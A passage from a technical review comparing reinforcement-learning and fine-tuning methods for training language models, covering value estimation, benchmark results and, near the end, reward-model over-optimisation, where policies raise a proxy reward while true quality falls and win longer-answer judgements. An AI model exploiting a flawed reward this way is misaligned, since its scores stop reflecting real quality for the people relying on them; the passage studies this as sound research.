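SPO-tree's lead over GRPO was 11.6 points at the tightest token limit and less than one point at the loosest. SPO-tree therefore mostly taught the policy to reach correct results in fewer tokens. This helps when answers take a lot of compute to generate, but it is not evidence that the policy learned to solve many more problems.

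### Surrogate rollouts in multi-turn tasks

Sampling continuations is even harder when the policy acts over many turns. Yu, Yang and colleagues (*ProAct*, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the number puzzle 2048 and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The model needed three to six seconds to reason about a single move, and one game of 2048 can last hundreds of moves, so playing many games to the end from every position would take far too long.

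Their Monte-Carlo critic therefore uses a program that picks random moves to finish the games. In 2048, the program can play more than 1,000 sequences of moves in less than three seconds. The value estimate for a position is the average total reward over $M$ random sequences of up to $T$ moves, with later rewards discounted in 2048. This requires a game simulator that can restart from any position, but the language model only has to propose the moves being evaluated.

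Yu and colleagues used the estimates in both GRPO and PPO. Their version of GRPO samples several moves from the same position and scores each by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the position it leads to. Their version of PPO takes a weighted average of a trained critic's prediction and the Monte-Carlo estimate.

Using a random player biases the estimate, which is the value of a position under random play rather than under the policy. A position that a good player would win can look hopeless if winning takes ten precise moves. Sampling more random sequences reduces the noise in the estimate but not this bias. The method works only when the estimates from random play rank the available moves in roughly the right order.

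In the game 2048, random play keeps merging tiles and earning points. Ten random sequences per position gave worse results than using the immediate reward alone, but 100 or 1,000 gave better ones. In Sokoban, random play rarely solves a level, so nearly all sequences earn nothing. Ten sequences worked better there than 100 or 1,000.

Yu and colleagues attribute the Sokoban result to averaging over many failures, which brings the values of different moves close together. This explanation seems incomplete, because averaging doesn't change the expected difference between two moves, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges small differences again. Sampling more sequences also brings the estimates closer to the values of moves under random play, which may be the wrong target.

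The Monte-Carlo critic improved both PPO and GRPO on the standard settings of both games when training started from a model that had already learned from search results. Its effect on PPO was mixed on altered versions. It lowered the score from 6,248.7 to 5,818.1 on a version of 2048 with different tile values, but raised the number of boxes placed per level from 0.90 to 1.18 on unseen Sokoban levels.

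### Estimating values once, before training

RLOO, GRPO and VinePPO have to keep sampling because the value changes as the policy improves. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, avoid this by estimating the value of the optimal policy, which stays fixed. For the KL-penalised objective, it depends only on the reward and the reference model:

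$$V^\star(x)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)\big]$$

A\*-PO samples eight answers per prompt from the reference model before training and replaces the expectation with an average over them. If two of the eight are right and $\beta=0.5$, the estimate is 0.48. This is higher than the reference model's pass rate of 0.25 because the optimal policy would solve the prompt more often.

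Training then needs only one new answer per prompt. The closed-form optimum from the first section implies that $\beta\log(\pi^\star/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $R-V^\star$ for every answer, so A\*-PO fits the policy to this equation by least squares:

$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\big(R(x,y)-\hat V^\star(x)\big)\Big)^2$$

Differentiating the loss shows how close it is to the methods above. Up to a constant factor, each step moves the policy along

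$$\Big(R-\hat V^\star-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This is a policy gradient with $\hat V^\star$ as the baseline and the KL penalty subtracted from the reward. Every token again gets the same credit, but the baseline no longer requires a group of answers during training.

Brantley and colleagues used $\beta=0.5$ to estimate the values and $\beta=0.001$ for the regression. With 0.001 in both places, the estimated value would be almost exactly 1 for any prompt with at least one right answer among its eight samples, so right answers would get almost no advantage. Using two different values of $\beta$ means that $\hat V^\star$ is not the optimal value for the regression objective, but it still works as a baseline because it doesn't depend on the new answer. However, the estimate stays fixed as the policy improves. Once the policy solves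 the example prompt every time, each right answer still gets an advantage of about 0.5 before the KL penalty, and this advantage adds noise.

On MATH, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with A\*-PO scored 76.2% on 500 test problems after 11.0 hours, including the time for the initial samples. PPO scored 74.4% after 20.5 hours and GRPO 73.2% after 20.2 hours. GRPO used only two answers per prompt, the smallest possible group, so the comparison did not test GRPO at its best. With the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, all three methods were about equally accurate, but A\*-PO was faster.

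Eight initial samples were also enough for longer reasoning, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. A\*-PO averaged 21.6% accuracy over four mathematics competitions, compared with 21.5% for PPO and 21.0% for GRPO. PPO did better with 32 attempts at each problem, solving 55.0% of the problems compared with A\*-PO's 50.8%.

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) adapts this regression to training systems in which the sampler runs an older copy of the policy. It uses that copy as the reference model, estimates $V^\star$ from groups of the copy's answers, and updates the copy at regular intervals. The method has to sample repeatedly during training instead of once beforehand, but its baseline is no longer tied to the original model.

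An optimal value function can also guide decoding without any change to the policy's parameters. If a network can predict $V^\star$ for partial answers, the optimal policy's next-token probabilities are

$$\pi^\star(y_t\mid s_t)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\,\exp\big(V^\star(s_{t+1})/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and they lead to optimal values of 0.4 and 0.9. At $\beta=0.25$, the second token's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.76. The network can learn these values from the final rewards of answers sampled from the frozen reference model, so its target stays fixed during training, unlike that of PPO's critic. But the network must evaluate the candidate tokens at every step of every answer, which shifts much of the computation from training to use. It also has to estimate the values of partial answers, which the critics in Kazemnejad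 and colleagues' tests did badly.

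## Results on tasks whose answers can be checked

Iterative fine-tuning needs neither a critic nor continuations, so the more elaborate methods are justified only if they outperform it. In published comparisons on tasks with a checker, its results range from 18 points above PPO to 18 points below GRPO.

### Expert iteration against PPO in 2024

Havrilla and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K and SVAMP, another set of short word problems. They compared expert iteration with PPO and with return-conditioned training, in which the policy learns from steps labelled good or bad and is later given a "good" label before writing each step. Some runs started from a model already fine-tuned on example solutions, and others from a pretrained model with two worked examples in its prompt.

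The table gives test accuracy in percent, first for the smaller model and then for the larger. The models decoded greedily, always picking the most likely token.

| Task and starting model | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, fine-tuned | 41 / 48 | 48 / 53 | 44 / 51 |
| GSM8K, pretrained | 5 / 3 | 31 / 40 | 32 / 41 |
| SVAMP, pretrained | 6 / 5 | 58 / 69 | 44 / 51 |

Return-conditioned training, which they tried only with the fine-tuned start, reached 45 and 51.

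From that start, PPO peaked after about 60,000 sampled answers, while expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both still took about a day, because PPO's memory use slowed its sampling and forced smaller batches. Expert iteration was probably sampling more answers than it needed. On GSM8K, starting from the pretrained model, reducing its samples from 96 answers per question to four made it as sample-efficient as PPO and lowered accuracy by only a few points.

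More detailed rewards did not help much. When PPO also rewarded intermediate steps that matched a reference solution, the smaller model scored 43 and the larger one 50, slightly worse than with the final reward alone. Adding a reward model trained to predict correctness raised the smaller model's score to 46 and left the larger one's at 51.

Havrilla and colleagues concluded that no method explored much beyond what the starting model could already write. If every method samples similar solutions, a more sophisticated update rule has little extra information to use. They also noted that text generation has no randomness beyond the policy's own sampling, and that imitating good outcomes is known to work well in such settings, whereas PPO's advantages tend to appear in more random environments.

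### Fine-tuning on samples from the current policy

By 2025, fine-tuning methods were usually compared with GRPO, and they had begun to sample new answers at every iteration. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) drew prompts from a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. At each iteration, they sampled four answers to each of 1,024 prompts. They tuned every method separately and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem.

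| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT (right answers only) | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ (RAFT with PPO's ratio and clipping) | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ trains only on correct answers, yet it scored within a point of GRPO on both models and higher than PPO. Iterative DPO, tested only on the Qwen model, scored 48.8.

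Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that such ties are to be expected. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same credit, so with 0-or-1 rewards it does weighted fine-tuning toward right answers and away from wrong ones. They replaced GRPO's weights with equal weights for right and wrong answers. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained this way scored 83.7%, compared with 82.4% for GRPO and 81.9% for PPO. Qwen3-8B scored 91.5%, compared with 92.1% for GRPO and 91.8% for PPO.

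They call the simplified method filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning, but the name is loose because the method also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which isn't imitation. With equal weights, and with groups whose answers are all right or all wrong removed, it is almost the same as Reinforce-Rej, which Xiong and colleagues present as a policy gradient. Reinforce-Rej scored 56.4 and 28.5 in their experiment. The equivalence therefore supports dropping GRPO's weights, but it doesn't establish that training on successes alone is enough.

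The third and largest comparison is in *NFT* (2025), which introduces a supervised method that also learns from failed answers and compares it with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which keeps only the correct ones. The main reinforcement-learning baseline is DAPO, a GRPO variant that drops prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong and raises the upper clipping limit. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rejection sampling averaged 48.3% over six mathematics benchmarks, GRPO 49.5%, DAPO 51.2% and NFT 51.7%. On a 32-billion-parameter model, rejection sampling reached 52.8%, DAPO 59.9% and NFT 59.2%, so DAPO's lead over rejection sampling was about seven points, up from three on the smaller model.

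### A controlled comparison on a hundred prompts

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, tried to separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the training data. If GRPO's advantage comes from ignoring prompts that are too easy or too hard, fine-tuning on a suitable selection of prompts should produce the same advantage.

In each synthetic problem, the model must filter and transform a range of integers in up to seven steps and give one number, such as the count or the median. The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. Chaudhry built three training sets: 100 easy prompts, 100 of mixed difficulty, and a curated subset of 73 mixed prompts that the base model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts.

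Rejection-sampling fine-tuning drew 192 answers per prompt from the base model, once, and trained on the distinct correct ones. Its learning rates and numbers of passes were tuned in a search over 27 runs. GRPO used one published recipe without tuning, for 300 steps of eight prompts with eight answers each, so it drew 19,200 answers on each of the easy, mixed and curated sets. Rejection sampling drew the same number on the easy and mixed sets but only 14,016 on the curated set.

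| Training prompts | Rejection sampling | GRPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

These accuracies were measured with greedy decoding on 300 test problems and averaged over three random seeds. The base model scored 67.3%, so fine-tuning barely changed accuracy. Chaudhry registered the curated comparison before training and added the other two after seeing the test results.

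GRPO's gains were mostly on hard problems, which the base model solved at most once in eight attempts. On these problems, the base model scored 29.0% and the fine-tuned models scored between 23.3% and 29.7%. The GRPO models scored 40.7%, 58.0% and 52.7% for the three training sets, in the table's order. On easy problems, every trained model scored between 92% and 97%.

Two checks support GRPO's lead over fine-tuning. Answers cut off at the length limit counted as failures, and GRPO had more of them, but it would still lead by at least 6.0 points if every cut-off answer from fine-tuning were right and every one from GRPO were wrong. The reward also has to measure correctness. In single control runs on the mixed prompts, a random reward lowered accuracy to 47.7%, and a reward for stating any final answer, right or wrong, gave 63.7%.

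The result covers one synthetic task, one base model, LoRA training and three seeds. It also depends on a fine-tuning baseline that scored almost the same as the base model, so GRPO's lead over that baseline is about as large as its whole improvement over the base model.

### Fresh samples

Chaudhry's rejection sampling trained only on the base model's answers, while GRPO resampled 300 times. In another experiment, three rounds of fine-tuning on the curated prompts, each using answers sampled from the latest policy, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, about 30%. That share is uncertain because the three-round version took more gradient steps and trained on more answers, and because evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

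*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, provides a cleaner test of whether fresh samples help. It compares fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on right answers sampled from the fixed starting model with fine-tuning it on right answers sampled from the current policy. The two did about equally well early in training, as expected, because the current policy was still almost identical to the starting model. Later, sampling from the current policy did clearly better. GRPO beat both, but that comparison is less clean because GRPO received graded scores from a reward model, while the fine-tuning runs used a rule that checked the result.

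Samples can also become outdated within a single iteration. RAFT++ is RAFT with PPO's probability ratio and clipping applied to a reused batch, and it scored 3.8 points higher than RAFT on the Qwen model. Adding only the ratio, which corrects for old samples, gave worse results than plain RAFT, so the gain seems to come mostly from clipping, which limits how far each batch can move the policy.

Fine-tuning can also use text that the policy never generated, which is even further off-policy. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) reports a matched comparison on abductive reasoning, which means inferring likely explanations from evidence. GRPO with a correctness reward beat fine-tuning on synthetic rationales on every held-out task with Qwen3-4B, and on 9 of 11 with a 7-billion-parameter model. This is evidence against imitating fixed text, but it doesn't test iterative fine-tuning, because the rationales were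 not the policy's own filtered answers.

How recently the training samples were generated can't fully explain why some methods outperform others. Xiong and colleagues resampled every iteration, and GRPO still overtook RAFT++ late in training. In Havrilla and colleagues' experiments, expert iteration beat PPO even though it used only a few rounds of sampling.

### Failed answers

Training on successes alone narrows the policy faster than training on failures as well. Xiong and colleagues tracked the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, but its entropy fell quickly. Its progress then slowed, and GRPO, whose entropy had fallen less, overtook it. On the Llama model, raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 kept entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ late in training.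 Failed answers therefore help partly by keeping the policy's outputs varied, which other settings, such as the clipping limit, can also do.

Samineni and colleagues directly tested the effect of adding failed answers to an otherwise similar method. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the policy must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | GRPO | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
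|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37.7 | 44.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71.4 | 53.6 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.0 | 56.9 | 54.9 |

Using failed answers raised the score by 12 points on one model and lowered it slightly on the other two. Differences between runs may explain some of this, and there is no trend with model size. The 32-billion-parameter runs in *NFT* give stronger evidence that failed answers help. The supervised method that used them beat the one that discarded them by 6.4 points and came within a point of DAPO.

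*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) trains only on wrong answers. Penalising them shifts probability to alternatives that were already likely under the model, and in many cases this matched or beat PPO and GRPO while keeping the answers varied. Samineni and colleagues used this method with their 1.5-billion-parameter model and scored 76.0% on GSM8K, close to GRPO's 78.2%. On Countdown, they scored exactly zero with both Qwen models. Before training, those models had solved fewer than one Countdown problem in a thousand, so the likely alternatives were probably wrong too.

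With rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, training on a prompt whose answers are all wrong makes each of those answers less likely without reinforcing any alternative. Xiong and colleagues found that removing such prompts improved their plain policy gradient more than any other single change. They attribute GRPO's success to ignoring these prompts automatically, because its advantages are zero when all the rewards for a prompt are equal. But subtracting the group mean also sets those advantages to zero, and in their experiment it did not increase reward and made the policy drift further. All-wrong prompts therefore seem to be harmful without a baseline, but it is not settled whether ignoring them explains GRPO's success.

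### Hard prompts

Curating the prompts recovered none of GRPO's advantage, though Chaudhry had predicted it would recover most of it. Accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with the full mixed set, a difference not much larger than the variation between machines. GRPO gained nothing from curation either, since it already ignores groups with uniform rewards. On the mixed prompts, the share of such groups rose from under 30% at the start to between 61% and 70% at the end.

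Choosing prompts doesn't even out how many right answers each one contributes, though. Rejection sampling on the mixed set of 100 prompts kept 7,961 right answers, but only 595 came from the 34 hard prompts. That is about 17 answers per hard prompt and 112 for each of the others.

At the first gradient step, plain reinforcement learning has the same imbalance, because training on the pooled right answers follows the same gradient as a plain policy gradient. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the weights, giving a prompt with a pass rate of 5% 2.3 times the weight of one at 50%. The larger difference probably comes later in training. As GRPO learns to solve a hard prompt, more of its samples succeed and the prompt contributes more, while prompts it has mastered stop contributing. A dataset sampled once keeps its original proportions through every pass.

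Capping the number of answers kept per prompt, as ReST-EM does, would reduce the imbalance without reinforcement learning. Chaudhry lists this as untested, and it would take fewer resources than any other experiment that could overturn the result.

The pattern also appears outside the synthetic task. In *NFT*'s comparison of 32-billion-parameter models, rejection sampling trailed DAPO by about 14 points on each of two AIME competitions. It trailed by three points on the easier MATH500 benchmark and led slightly on the AMC 2023 competition. A benchmark that the starting model mostly solves will therefore understate the difference between the methods.

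### Tuning and the choice of opponent

PPO scored lower than GRPO in the one experiment above that tuned both carefully. Xiong and colleagues found that plain RAFT matched PPO on the Qwen model and was one point behind it on Llama, but trailed GRPO by 4.0 points on Qwen and 2.5 on Llama. The choice of baseline therefore explains part of the disagreement between the 2024 and 2026 results. GRPO's advantage over PPO isn't universal, since Samineni and colleagues found the two within half a point of each other on GSM8K.

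The 2024 version of PPO also lacked later improvements to the critic. Havrilla and colleagues attached the critic to the policy network to save memory, trained with LoRA, and made four passes over every batch, more than recent recipes do. They needed a KL penalty of 0.05 to prevent collapse. Their result is good evidence that expert iteration could beat the PPO of that time on short problems. None of the comparisons here compares iterative fine-tuning with PPO that has a bounded critic and a length-adaptive $\lambda$.

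Fine-tuning baselines also have weaknesses. Chaudhry tuned the learning rate and number of passes, but not the number of answers kept per prompt or how often to resample, which seem more likely to matter. His selected runs also made four or eight passes over answers to at most 100 prompts, whereas Xiong and colleagues used thousands of times as many problems. ReST-EM did poorly in the VinePPO experiment, where repeated passes over one round of samples also accompanied overfitting.

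Starting scores need the same care because they can differ widely between evaluations of the same model. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 41.3% on MATH500 in Xiong and colleagues' evaluation and 69.0% in *NFT*. After GRPO, it scored 81.3% and 80.4%, respectively. Prompt format and sampling temperature probably account for most of the difference before training, so much of an apparent gain can come from learning to produce an answer the checker can read. Chaudhry's control with the format reward is consistent with this. It raised accuracy on sampled (not greedy) answers from 42.5% to 60.3%, a larger gain than any fine-tuning run on right answers produced.

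Iterative fine-tuning probably performs about as well as reinforcement learning when it resamples often, limits each update and trains on many prompts of moderate difficulty. It does worse on hard problems and in long runs, where it stops producing new correct answers to train on.

### Reliability or new abilities

Researchers also disagree about whether training with any of these methods extends the range of problems a policy can solve or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The usual test is pass@k at a large k. If only reliability improves, single-attempt accuracy rises while pass@k stays the same.

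*DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning improved a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy under majority voting but not its pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. Chaudhry found that the base model solved 98.0% of 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 95.7% to 96.7% for the GRPO models, a difference within the noise. Havrilla and colleagues saw pass@96 on GSM8K rise from 72% to 80% with expert iteration, but the 72% came from a starting model that had trained for four passes on example solutions. A model trained for only two passes reached 76% without any reinforcement learning.

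*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that, in several model families, reinforcement learning mainly changed the ranking of tokens the base model already favoured, at the few points where that model was uncertain. The paper's alternative, ReasonMaxxer, fine-tunes only at those points, using contrasts between the base model's own answers. It matched or beat reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks with orders of magnitude less compute.

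But pass@k can fail to show that training extended the range of problems a model can solve when the base model already solves nearly all of those tested. The base model in Chaudhry's test scored 98.0%, so the test could not have shown more than two points of improvement. The result is strong evidence that training improved reliability, but hardly any evidence about problems the base model can't solve.

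*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies the structure of Countdown solutions by representing each one as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the policy could handle problems with more numbers than those in its training data and produce new tree shapes, which suggests that it was reusing the smaller calculations in new combinations. It learned shallow, balanced trees before deep ones and remained unreliable on some lopsided shapes.

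*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar effect on mathematics. Its training prompts chain two problems, so that the second needs the result of the first. On chains of three, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.4% after this training and 40.3% after training on ordinary problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the averages were 78.4% and 58.5%. These accuracies are averaged over eight attempts, so they don't rule out that the base models could already solve the longer chains occasionally.

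Two papers with synthetic tasks suggest that reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills in new ways only if it has already learned each skill. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to combine facts it had memorised with facts supplied in the prompt. GRPO produced a general ability to do this only when the starting model had learned both skills separately. A model fine-tuned directly on the combined task scored 90.26% on familiar kinds of question but failed on new combinations. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also finds that the model must learn the component skills first. In its experiments, reinforcement learning generalised worst to unseen combinations when the earlier fine-tuning had already covered every combination used in the reinforcement learning.

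The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a problem takes three steps and the policy gets each right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in a thousand attempts, so the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is only 6%, and the problem looks out of reach. If training raises each step to 90%, the policy solves the problem 73% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the policy can now solve a problem that no practical amount of sampling would have solved before. For this to happen, the policy must already have some success on the steps, which is why the component skills matter, and there must be training prompts on which those steps sometimes earn a reward.

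## Results against a learned reward model, and over-optimisation

When a checker supplies the reward, a higher score nearly always means more correct answers. But a reward model's score can rise while the answers get worse, so experiments with reward models need a separate judge, usually human raters or a strong language model. The judge compares two answers to the same prompt, and the *win rate* is the share of comparisons that the trained policy wins.

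### PPO ahead of expert iteration

Early evidence favoured PPO. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B on 10,000 example responses. They collected preferences between pairs of the fine-tuned model's answers to another 10,000 instructions, and fitted a reward model to these preferences. They trained the policy against this reward model with PPO and with expert iteration. They also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and returns the highest-scoring of $n$ answers.

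The researchers compared each method's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. They ran the comparison once with crowdworkers, who supplied the preferences and judged the results, and once with a pool of 13 simulated annotators made from prompted language models. The table gives win rates in percent, each with a standard error of a little under two percentage points.

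| Method | Simulated annotators | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Best-of-$n$ | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |

According to the crowdworkers, PPO gained almost 11 points and expert iteration gained next to nothing. Yet expert iteration trained on the very answers that best-of-$n$ selects, and those answers beat the starting model's comfortably. The reward model could therefore recognise better answers, but fine-tuning on them passed on only part of the improvement. The RAFT policy of Dong and colleagues fell short of its own selected samples in the same way. (The *AlpacaFarm* paper gives $n$ for the crowdworkers' best-of-$n$ result as 1,024 in one table and 16 in another, so the size of that search is uncertain.)

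Some of PPO's lead may come from its longer answers. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, best-of-16 answers 570, and PPO's answers 637. Both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer answers. This bias also led the crowdworkers to give the 7-billion-parameter PPO model a higher win rate than ChatGPT, which was instructed to stay under 1,000 characters. On a related benchmark without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the PPO model won 44%.

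### Llama 2 and ReST

Iterative fine-tuning did much better in a large production effort. Meta trained five successive versions of its Llama 2 chat model on human preferences. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning up to the fourth version, and after that ran PPO on the fine-tuned model before sampling again. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated samples, and the smaller ones trained on the answers selected from them.

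Meta kept collecting preferences as the policy improved, so each round could use a better reward model than the last. Up to the third version, each model trained only on samples from its immediate predecessor, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data, which largely fixed the problem.

The finished 70-billion-parameter model's lead over ChatGPT was smaller when the judge was less closely tied to the training reward. Judged by Meta's own reward models, it beat ChatGPT by a wide margin. With GPT-4 as the judge, its win rate was a little over 60%. Human raters compared answers to about 4,000 prompts, none of which involved coding or reasoning. They preferred the model in 36% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called the other 31.5% ties. PPO's contribution can't be separated from that of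 rejection sampling, because these results are for the whole pipeline.

ReST's second round of sampling shows a similar gap, since it raised the reward but human raters liked the translations less. Overall, ReST still improved translations on the IWSLT 2014 and WMT 2020 benchmarks by both automatic metrics and human evaluation, according to *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024).

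### SuperHF and unstable PPO runs

Mukobi and colleagues ranked the methods in the opposite order to *AlpacaFarm*, using the same base model, LLaMA-7B. They trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data, then used one to train the language models and the other to test them. They compared PPO with SuperHF, their method that takes one training step per round. When they started from the raw pretrained model, SuperHF raised the test reward and PPO did not. When they first fine-tuned the model on about 12,000 example responses, both methods raised the test reward, but SuperHF raised it more.

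GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers from eight models, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings. SuperHF trained from the fine-tuned model ranked highest. Both PPO models and SuperHF trained from the raw model lost rating points, although that SuperHF run had raised the reward. Mukobi and colleagues suspect over-optimisation. The ranking is fragile because GPT-4's preferences were circular. It preferred the top SuperHF model to Alpaca, Alpaca to a model fine-tuned directly on the preferred answers, and that model to the top SuperHF model.

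PPO was also much harder to tune. In a sweep of 100 runs over various settings, 37% of the PPO runs diverged and only 15% increased the reward, compared with 85.4% of the SuperHF runs. Getting PPO to an acceptable level took months and hundreds of runs. But with the best settings fixed, the two methods were about equally stable across 20 random seeds, so PPO's instability was mostly due to the choice of settings.

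### RLOO, RAFT and PPO with the same reward model

Ahmadian and colleagues compared PPO with critic-free methods on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and answering in dialogues from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. GPT-4 judged each policy's answers against the originals in the dataset. The table gives win rates in percent. The policy gradient in the fifth row uses $\lambda=1$, no clipping and a learned critic like PPO's.

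| Method | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, 4 answers | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, 2 answers | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 2 answers | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| Policy gradient with critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RAFT beat PPO in every column, even when it used only two answers per prompt. But the PPO run on Llama had clearly gone wrong. Its dialogue answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 53 to 62 for RLOO and RAFT. Replies of a dozen words will lose most comparisons whatever their other merits, so the 32-point gap between PPO and RLOO is little evidence of how a working PPO run would compare.

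The comparison between RLOO and RAFT is more informative, because both use the same samples and neither has a critic. Averaged over the three columns, RLOO led by 2.4 points with four answers per prompt and by 5.3 with two. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the lead to RLOO learning from every answer, while RAFT discards all but the best.

They tested this explanation by adding random noise to the reward. The training reward fell for both methods, but much further for RAFT at the higher noise levels. A simple model shows why this is expected. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. The best-scoring of $n$ answers then exceeds the average answer in true quality by only 71% as much as it would without noise, because a high score partly reflects noise. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the quality, the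 figure is 32%. This kind of noise cancels in RLOO's average gradient, so it slows learning without changing the gradient's average direction.

A reward model's real errors do more harm because they don't cancel out. If the model overrates confident-sounding answers, it does so every time, and RLOO will learn to write such answers just as RAFT will. Ahmadian and colleagues say they did not study over-optimisation, but one of their results may be a sign of it. Win rates generally followed test rewards, but on Pythia's dialogues RLOO with two answers had a higher win rate than RLOO with four.

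PPO beat expert iteration in *AlpacaFarm* but lost to SuperHF and RAFT in two other comparisons, all on models of about 7 billion parameters. The simplest explanation is that the PPO implementations varied more in quality than the methods did. All three comparisons also predate the fixes to PPO's critic, so they are poor evidence of how a well-built PPO run would perform today.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward model

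Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every step of training, so it is hard to see exactly where quality peaks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting a reward model play the part of the humans. The experiment had four steps:

1. Take a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treat its scores as the truth. This is the *gold* reward model.
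2. Sample pairs of answers from the starting policy and have the gold model label which answer of each pair is better, for 100,000 pairs.
3. Train smaller *proxy* reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
4. Optimise a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy, by best-of-$n$ sampling or PPO, and record both scores along the way.

The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then flattened and fell. Gao and colleagues fitted its change from the starting policy as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

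$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy ($\beta$ here is unrelated to the KL coefficient). Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast quality improves at the start, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The PPO formula fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

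Setting the derivatives to zero shows that best-of-$n$ peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and PPO at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Best-of-$n$ loses its whole gain at twice its peak distance, which is four times the KL. PPO loses its whole gain at about 2.7 times its peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL, so its decline is more gradual relative to the distance at which it peaks.

Quadrupling the KL of best-of-$n$ takes a very large number of samples, because the KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$. If quality peaked at 3 nats (about $n=54$), the gain would be gone at 12 nats (about $n=440{,}000$). Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the curve from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still predicted the gold score well when they ran best-of-$n$ up to $n=60{,}000$.

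Larger proxies and more preference data both gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A larger policy did not over-optimise faster. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

The same over-optimisation pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. The PPO formula also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL.

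### Why equal KL is not equal optimisation

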